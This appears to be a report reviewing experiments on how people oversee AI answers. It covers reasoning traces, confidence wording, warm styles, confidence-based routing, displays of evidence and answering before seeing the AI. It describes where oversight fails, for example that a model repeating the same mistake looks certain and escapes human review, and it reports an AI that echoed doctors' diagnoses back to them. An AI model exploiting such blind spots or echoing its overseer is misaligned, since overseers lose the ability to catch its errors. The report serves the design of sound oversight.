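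Participants were much more confident in answers with surer wording. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them identify errors. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The longer explanations usually contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that padding alone would raise confidence. Still, training a model on readers' approval could reward length and confident wording without making the answers more accurate.

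People were right to respond to expressions of doubt when the doubt was genuine. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so they simulated honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination then improved for all three models.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because few participants knew enough to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. When a model is unsure, saying so would probably be more useful to an overseer who can pass the question to an expert than to one who has to answer it herself.

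### Showing the model's reasoning

Many AI systems now also display a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, either in full or as a summary. Developers present these traces as a way to make systems more transparent. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether they help by giving 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot on each problem, and it was right on five of the ten. They saw either its answer alone, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace followed by a button that revealed the answer.

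| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The most informative comparison is between answers alone and summaries, because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, a small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but participants solved no more problems. They may still have relied on the answers differently, since accepting more right answers and more wrong ones could leave their scores unchanged.

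Participants who saw full traces solved 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only answers, but this comparison is weaker. OpenAI provides only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for the full traces. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in writing style or the kinds of mistakes they made. The button was another difference. The result could be due to the length of the traces, the model that wrote them or the way participants reached the answer.

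After reading the model's reasoning, participants in both trace groups also rated their confidence in its answer on a scale of 0 to 100. They averaged 77 with summaries and 78 with full traces. The model was right only half the time, so the calibration gap was about +27 points if the ratings are read as probabilities. The group that saw only answers wasn't asked this question, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the reasoning.

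People's confidence in their own responses was no more useful. Fernandes and colleagues scored it with the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *c_i* is a participant's confidence in response *i*, as a proportion, and *y_i* is 1 if the response was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The average was 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, all worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by giving a confidence of 50% every time.

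Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimation partly to processing fluency. Participants found the chatbot more interesting to use when it displayed its reasoning, and those who found it more interesting overestimated their scores more. In a statistical model that included both interest and trust, only interest predicted overestimation. But participants rated both after the task, the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.65), and the researchers did not vary interest independently. The three groups also gave similar estimates of their own scores, so people who saw full traces overestimated the most because they solved fewer problems.

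Participants' comments suggest that people used the same display in very different ways. Among those who saw full traces, about 35% used the chatbot as their main source of answers, while 21% worked out their own answer first and compared it with the model's. Among those who saw summaries, the figures were 27.5% and 29%. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (*r* = 0.18). The ministry therefore can't use self-reports to identify careful overseers.

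### Flaws that readers miss

Displayed reasoning could still be worthwhile if overseers used it to find mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people. Each saw a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other cases the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict, then whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

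| Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If flags on sound reasoning count as false alarms, d′ (a measure of how well readers tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning) is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. The argument about reminders was missing a step, because it didn't say how the districts had entered the pilot.

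Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning that six models produced for 200 situations, and it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of its judgments. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because writers often leave out steps that readers can easily supply. When the six models looked for the planted flaws, omissions were the hardest for them to find too. They caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A second AI that checks the first may therefore miss the same flaws that the overseer misses, although more specific instructions can help it.

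Trust was closely related to whether participants agreed with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Participants who missed a planted flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who flagged one gave 1.99. People who agree with an answer may trust the system and not examine its reasoning. But noticing a flaw could also have lowered both agreement and trust. Each person judged only one situation, and the researchers didn't vary agreement, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Park and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that agreement reduces attention.

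The experiment also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by using words such as "might" or "definitely." Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust hardly changed. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, surer wording greatly increased participants' confidence in the answers. This may be because those participants had little other information for judging factual answers, while people judging a moral situation usually have opinions of their own.

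Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize reasoning less. Their averages seem to include the sound reasoning, since participants flagged an average of 58% of the three flawed kinds, so some of the drop in flagging could be fewer false alarms. However, the drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably did cause participants to miss some real flaws.

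Heavy workloads may make the problem worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written answers that were wrong. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

### Warm and conversational answers

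A chatbot's conversational style can also raise trust in it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person submitted a question and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

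They also tested a verification tool that let users see whether evidence supported the answer. Some participants could press a button to check, some had to press it before continuing, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and the rest had neither button nor icon. The icon had no effect. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did. Those who chose to press it may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the required button better tests whether checking changes people's minds. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether the tool would also lower trust in true answers, as the general warning did in the ministry's test.

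In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as plant biodiversity and man-eating animals, and showed them answers from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with a friendly offer to continue. The warm version made people agree more often with wrong answers. It may also have made them agree more often with right ones, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

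Extra length may have contributed to the effect, since the warm version added an opening and a closing line. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so an ordinary chatbot may already have some of the same effect.

Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Participants who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject a correct answer. Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search didn't. An overseer with a good checking tool may therefore still check the wrong answers.

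### When an answer is always available

Overseers can often decline to make a decision, for example by passing the case to a specialist. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

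Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, those with access to AI could send it the question. In the next three, they could request an answer the AI had given earlier. In the last, such an answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of responses in which people declined.

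| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% |

When nobody was paid for accuracy, people gave the right answer 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. This drop resulted from choosing questions that the AI got wrong, so it doesn't indicate how AI affects accuracy in general. In the second experiment, without payment, AI reduced "I don't know" responses by 16 percentage points and right answers by 18, so wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. People therefore used the AI for more than filling gaps in their knowledge, and some must have given up right answers they would have found by themselves.

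Their confidence rose at the same time. Without AI, unpaid participants in the second experiment had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 in their answers and were right 28% of the time, so they were almost perfectly calibrated. With AI, unpaid participants had an average confidence of 75.9, about 2.6 times as high, and were right 10% of the time, a gap of about 66 points. Marcoccia and colleagues write that confidence nearly doubled, which describes the paid participants, whose confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

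Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. In the second and third experiments, they asked for the AI's answer on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and 5.3 to 5.4 when they weren't. Across the three experiments with payment, people with AI were right 14% to 17% of the time if they were paid and 7% to 11% if they weren't. But paid participants with AI still rarely declined to answer, even when reminded of the payments before each question. Based on the averages in the second experiment, paid participants would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and 38 cents with it.

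The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that people failed to recognize an unreliable AI, but not that relying on it was unreasonable. The researchers argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That conclusion is too strong, because participants had no obvious way to know that the AI was bad at these particular questions. Someone whose usual chatbot knows a lot about films could reasonably expect this one to know the color of a uniform, and the leading models the researchers tried were in fact often right on all but the hardest question.

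They also don't show that fluency was the cause. Nobody compared the AI's answers with less fluent ones, or with the same answers from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI, felt that having an answer available made it easier to commit, or stopped thinking because the answer was fluent. The practical risk for the ministry is similar in each case. If the analyst can send difficult questions to an epidemiologist, she may do so less often when the assistant's answer is already on her screen.

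### Whether displayed reasons invite deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, conclude that developers and trainers should actively discourage people from asking AI systems for the reasons behind their answers. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment. They argue that a reasoning trace, in which a model may write that it has reconsidered the evidence and revised an assumption, resembles a person thinking. This makes it natural for people to treat the system as something they could delegate a judgment to.

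Lack and colleagues think this resemblance leads people to defer only if they also believe that the system is more knowledgeable or objective than they are. Everyone accepts that other people can think, but few would ask a random person to calculate a drug dose. When people do defer, they may let the system's reasons replace their own assessment of the evidence, when those reasons should only add to it. Lack and colleagues also describe a fallacy of composition, in which people see a system succeed at a narrow task and infer that it is competent at others. The ministry's analyst may have made both mistakes, if ten correct facts gave the assistant authority and its explanation of the pilot looked like the work of a careful colleague.

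A reasoning trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate trace could persuade someone to accept a wrong answer, so making traces more faithful wouldn't remove the danger.

Some of the experimental results fit this argument. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of reasoning slightly raised trust. Liao and Sundar's results partly fit, since a conversational manner made the assistant seem less like a machine. But their results suggest that seeming human can raise trust directly, whereas Lack and colleagues argue that it only makes deference possible and that perceived authority then brings it about. None of these experiments varied how authoritative the AI seemed, so none tested the argument's central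 step.

Other results count against hiding the reasons. Marcoccia and colleagues instructed their AI to answer briefly, and people still followed it instead of admitting ignorance. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment who saw no reasoning also overestimated their scores, by 1.7 problems out of ten. Hiding the reasons would therefore leave much of the problem in place, and it would deprive overseers of evidence. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment flagged about two-thirds of contradictions and invented details, which they couldn't have found from the verdict alone. Those who flagged a flaw trusted the system less.

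Whether reasons help probably depends on what the overseer already knows. Lack and colleagues write that traces don't necessarily increase deference. They cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which laypeople who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. An epidemiologist who read the assistant's argument about reminders would probably have asked how the ministry chose the districts for the pilot. The analyst didn't think to ask, and a longer explanation of the same argument would not have prompted her to. She might have learned that the districts had volunteered if the assistant had also given the case against its recommendation.

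## Deciding what the overseer sees and which cases they check

An organization that uses an AI system can choose which answers a person checks and what that person sees beside each one. Jain and colleagues tested both choices at Google DeepMind, using their 1,918 labeled sentences from Gemini's answers. They trained another AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check the sentences. They then tried to find out when people should take over from this checker and what help those people would need.

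The checker split each sentence into factual claims and searched the web for evidence about each one. It then picked out the most relevant quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. Software rejected any output with a quotation that did not appear word for word in the search results. Because the checker produced these parts separately, the researchers could show people some of them and hide the rest.

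### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers had recruited them online without selecting for fact-checking skill. About five people rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix. Whichever figure is correct, replacing the checker with people on every sentence would have made the results worse.

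Jain and colleagues therefore replaced it only where it was unsure. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted outputs, which left 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{runs that gave the most common verdict}}{\text{all valid runs}}$$

The confidence was 94% if 31 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate," and 61% if only 20 did. It could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts.

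People took over wherever confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences. On these, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The gain from routing cases in this way depends on how many cases go to people and how much better people are at them:

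$$\text{gain} = \text{share routed} \times (\text{human accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy}) = \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

Both accuracies cover only the routed cases. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the checker alone.

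Routing leaves many errors where no person will see them. The checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences it kept. Even if people had perfectly judged the other 280 sentences, which were routed to them, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. If the ministry routes answers this way, the analyst should also check a random sample of the confident ones. At the error rate in this study, a sample of 100 would contain about eight mistakes.

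### When routing makes results worse

Routing works only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident. If the checker's confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would have been an ordinary sample, on which the checker would have been right about 87.7% of the time and people about 80.6%. Giving those sentences to people would then have lowered overall accuracy by about one point, to 86.7%.

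An overconfident AI system can still be suitable for routing if its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. But nobody should read its stated confidence as the chance that an answer is right. If a system is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, a threshold of 62% would send almost nothing to people. The ministry has to set the threshold using answers that experts have already checked, and reset it whenever the developer updates the model.

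A more serious problem is that agreement between runs measures only consistency, so a system that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. If, in 48 of 50 runs, the ministry's assistant overlooked the fact that districts had volunteered, its confidence in the argument about reminders would be 96%, and the analyst would never see the argument. Jain and colleagues found that agreement tracked accuracy fairly well for factual claims, but that doesn't show it would for causal arguments. The ministry should check whether it does for each kind of question separately, though it can't check this in the same way for judgments with no answer key.

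For routing to help, people also have to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. It helped in the DeepMind study because human accuracy fell less than the checker's on the sentences where the checker was unsure.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested what to show people on the uncertain cases. They split people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw one of nine displays. Most of the displays combined different parts of the checker's output. This was a hard test for any display, because the checker was less accurate on these sentences than people working without help. The table shows how often people were right in three of the groups. The paper doesn't state the 45%, which follows from its other figures.

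| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

With the explanation and verdict, people did much better when the checker was right and much worse when it was wrong. Search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even where the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a person who saw only the quotations could still reach the right one.

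Adding a confidence score to the explanation and verdict did not prevent over-reliance. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. Every display carried several warnings, but these didn't prevent over-reliance either. In a follow-up, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, and those who saw the explanation and verdict still over-relied on the checker.

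A bare verdict can also sway experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

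The advantage of quotations over no help is less certain than it looks in the table. It was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), but a comparison of nine displays could easily produce one result that strong by chance. Quotations also didn't do significantly better than most of the other displays, including the one with the explanation and verdict.

To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation display with 264 people. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of this gain may have come from practice. In a later round, people with more practice were right on these sentences 74.1% of the time without help, close to the 75.1% for individuals who had seen quotations.

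In that later round, quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Routing still did, raising accuracy to 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. The full display, which included the confidence score, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Of the study's two remedies, routing therefore has the better evidence. The ministry should retest any display as its staff gain experience, because one that helps a beginner may mislead the same person months later.

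Every display also made people slower, which could make it less useful to overseers as well as add to the wage bill. *AI Watchdog (2026)* summarizes five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An overseer with a long queue may ignore a display that takes more time than it saves.

### Arguments for and against an answer

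Quotations are less useful when looking something up can't settle the problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what helps people judge answers they can't verify. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

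The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
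| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell the difference. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, by about 14 and 4 points. But the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it also helped people tell them apart. Measured by d′, which captures this ability, the full trace (about 0.57) did as well as arguments for and against (0.54), and both did better than the answer alone (0.16).

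The sample is small, and most of the differences between displays could be due to chance. In the adjusted analysis, only two comparisons of people's decisions were significant. People who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of a correct decision compared with people who saw both sides (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). People who saw only the argument for the answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (1.11 to 2.70). People who saw both sides did not differ significantly on any measure of accuracy from those who saw the full trace or its summary. Fernandes and colleagues are more pessimistic about traces, and conclude that showing them is unlikely to make people's confidence better calibrated.

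The evidence better supports showing overseers a case both for and against an answer than showing them only the case for it. Showing both matters most when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Participants, however, preferred the one-sided argument, rating it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided one.

A case against an answer is useful only if it identifies a specific flaw. In one of the experiment's examples, DeepSeek answered a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer only listed mistakes that someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution. The ministry's analyst could use the objection that "the districts volunteered, and their uptake was already higher", but not a general warning that "pilot results may not apply elsewhere". The assistant may also miss the useful objection, since a model that overlooked a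 flaw when making an argument can overlook it again when criticizing that argument.

Jain and colleagues tried a longer version of the same idea, showing people two full outputs from the checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the checker was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people. The display had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading it.

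### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer can also commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made people answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

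When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. In the forcing designs, that fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without, so people in the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short delay.

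Later results are mixed. Spillner and colleagues found that people who answered first were more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people made diagnoses from X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback (9.6 points among students), and rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback.

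*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then revised averaged 82%. The difference was not significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Because the AI performed well on these cases, the trial provides little evidence about how the order affects people's response to wrong advice.

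The trial did find a risk in letting the doctor go first. The AI received the doctor's answers before giving an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI seems to have anchored on what the doctor wrote. An overseer could then mistake the AI's repetition of her own opinion for confirmation. If the ministry asks its analyst to answer first, it should hide her answer from the assistant until the assistant has given its own.

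### Expressions of uncertainty

An AI system can also state its doubts in words, such as "I'm not certain, but." Steyvers and colleagues found that people responded sensibly to such wording when it matched the model's real confidence. Because people respond to stated confidence, misplaced certainty can mislead them. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing clinicians an AI's level of certainty improved their diagnoses overall but worsened them when the certainty shown was high. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online experiment with 68 people, found that cues about certainty raised people's trust and their confidence in their decisions.

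In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared two ways of expressing doubt. They asked 400 people to answer two LSAT logic questions and count the contents of jars in two pictures. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good. Some people saw the advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. Others saw it with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. Another group saw advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the logic questions, using the measures of switching and holding firm described earlier.

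| Display | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | Kept own answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% |
| Hint instead of an answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and hints made people better at resisting wrong advice, but also seem to have made them less willing to take correct advice. Only the reminder appeared to help with both. It added hardly any time, while the other two displays slowed people down significantly. But none of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right, and the reminder did not make people better at choosing when to follow advice on the jars.

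The reminder's success is surprising, since the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had no effect. The reminder was tested on only two logic questions, so the result may not carry over to others. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a message that appears on every answer. Highlighting may have produced a weak result because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the claim is to be true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" even when it is confident of the fact, or write a false claim in very predictable words.

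For the ministry, the most useful expression of uncertainty would be one based on the assistant's measured accuracy on similar questions. "The assistant has been right on 70% of questions like this" gives the analyst information she can't get from the assistant's tone. She still wouldn't know which 30% are wrong, so the figure should come with something to check or someone to ask.

### Sources

A list of sources resembles the quotations in the DeepMind study, but an overseer can't benefit from a source she doesn't open. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Biswas and Lin cite other evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*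 (2025), people tend to trust output with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but their trust typically falls once they check.

These findings favor showing the relevant passage instead of a link. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that every quotation came from the page it cited, so people didn't have to verify that. They still had to decide whether the page was trustworthy and whether the passage supported the claim. An explanation beside the evidence may sometimes help them decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, some participants reported noticing errors in the AI's logic when its explanation didn't match the evidence.

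Even perfect quotations may not reveal that an argument is flawed. Every figure in the argument about reminders was correct, so seeing a passage from the pilot report beside each one might have made the analyst trust the recommendation more. She needed the passage describing how districts joined the pilot. A search for evidence about the assistant's claims might not find that passage, because the assistant made no claim about how districts joined.

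### Separating facts from inferences

The assistant could instead mark which parts of its output are recalled facts and which are inferences. None of the experiments above tested labels of this kind, so the case for them rests on argument alone. For the recommendation about reminders, the labels might read:

- **Fact from the pilot report:** Uptake was higher in the districts that sent reminders.
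- **Inference:** The reminders caused the difference.
- **Assumption:** Without reminders, uptake in those districts would have been the same as elsewhere.

The assumption is the most useful line because it gives the analyst something specific to investigate. But a model that has missed a flaw may also leave out the assumption that would reveal it, or label an inference as a fact. The labels could then do harm by making the rest of the text look safe.

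*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The abstract reports that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the questions about changed steps, not with no questions at all. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was lower with the questions about assumptions than with no questions. The experiment therefore gives the ministry no good reason to expect that pointing out assumptions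 will be enough.

People may also need different prompts for different flaws. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify in writing whether they accepted an AI's suggestions for their essays. Those who rejected a suggestion containing an invalid inference mostly identified the faulty logic. When a suggestion relied on a factually invalid theory, some students rejected it because it didn't suit their argument, without questioning the theory itself. Others accepted flawed suggestions with justifications as brief as "stronger evidence." Requiring explanations can help a manager see what an overseer is checking, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer will look for the relevant flaw.

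The ministry could test labels cheaply by giving one group of staff the assistant's ordinary answers, a second group the same answers with facts and inferences marked, and a third group the marked answers with assumptions added. Half the answers should contain only correct facts but have a planted flaw in the reasoning. Labels would be worth having if staff accepted fewer flawed answers without rejecting more sound ones. The test should include some labels that the assistant got wrong, since staff will encounter those too.

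### Matching the display to the task

The table below suggests a starting point for each kind of task. The advice on factual claims and large batches has the most direct support, which comes from the DeepMind study. The advice on arguments draws on the small experiment by Palod and colleagues. The rest is a reasonable guess that the ministry should test on its own staff.

| Type of task | What to show the overseer | Failure to watch for |
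|---|---|---|
| Factual claim that a source can settle | Search results and exact quotations, without the AI's verdict | The quotations are genuine but irrelevant, or the source is unreliable |
| Large batch of similar factual checks | Only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, plus a random sample of the rest | The AI is confidently wrong, so nobody sees the error |
| Calculation, code or proof | The output with the result of an independent test or proof checker | The test passes but doesn't cover what the user needs |
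| Causal argument or recommendation | Specific arguments for and against, with the main assumptions and how the data were collected | Every fact is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| Choice between options with no answer key | The options and evidence first, then the AI's preference after the overseer has recorded her own | The overseer abandons a sound choice, or the AI repeats her opinion back to her |
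| Question beyond the overseer's expertise | The AI's measured accuracy on similar questions, with an easy way to consult an expert | The overseer accepts a confident answer instead of asking for help |

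## Choosing and training overseers

Showing the analyst how districts joined the pilot will help only if she understands why that matters. The ministry could give the job to someone who already understands this, train the analyst, or do neither and assume that she will know when to doubt the assistant after using it for a few months.

### Learning from repeated use

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to say whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the correct answer). In a trial run, people got 47% of the questions right, slightly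 worse than guessing.

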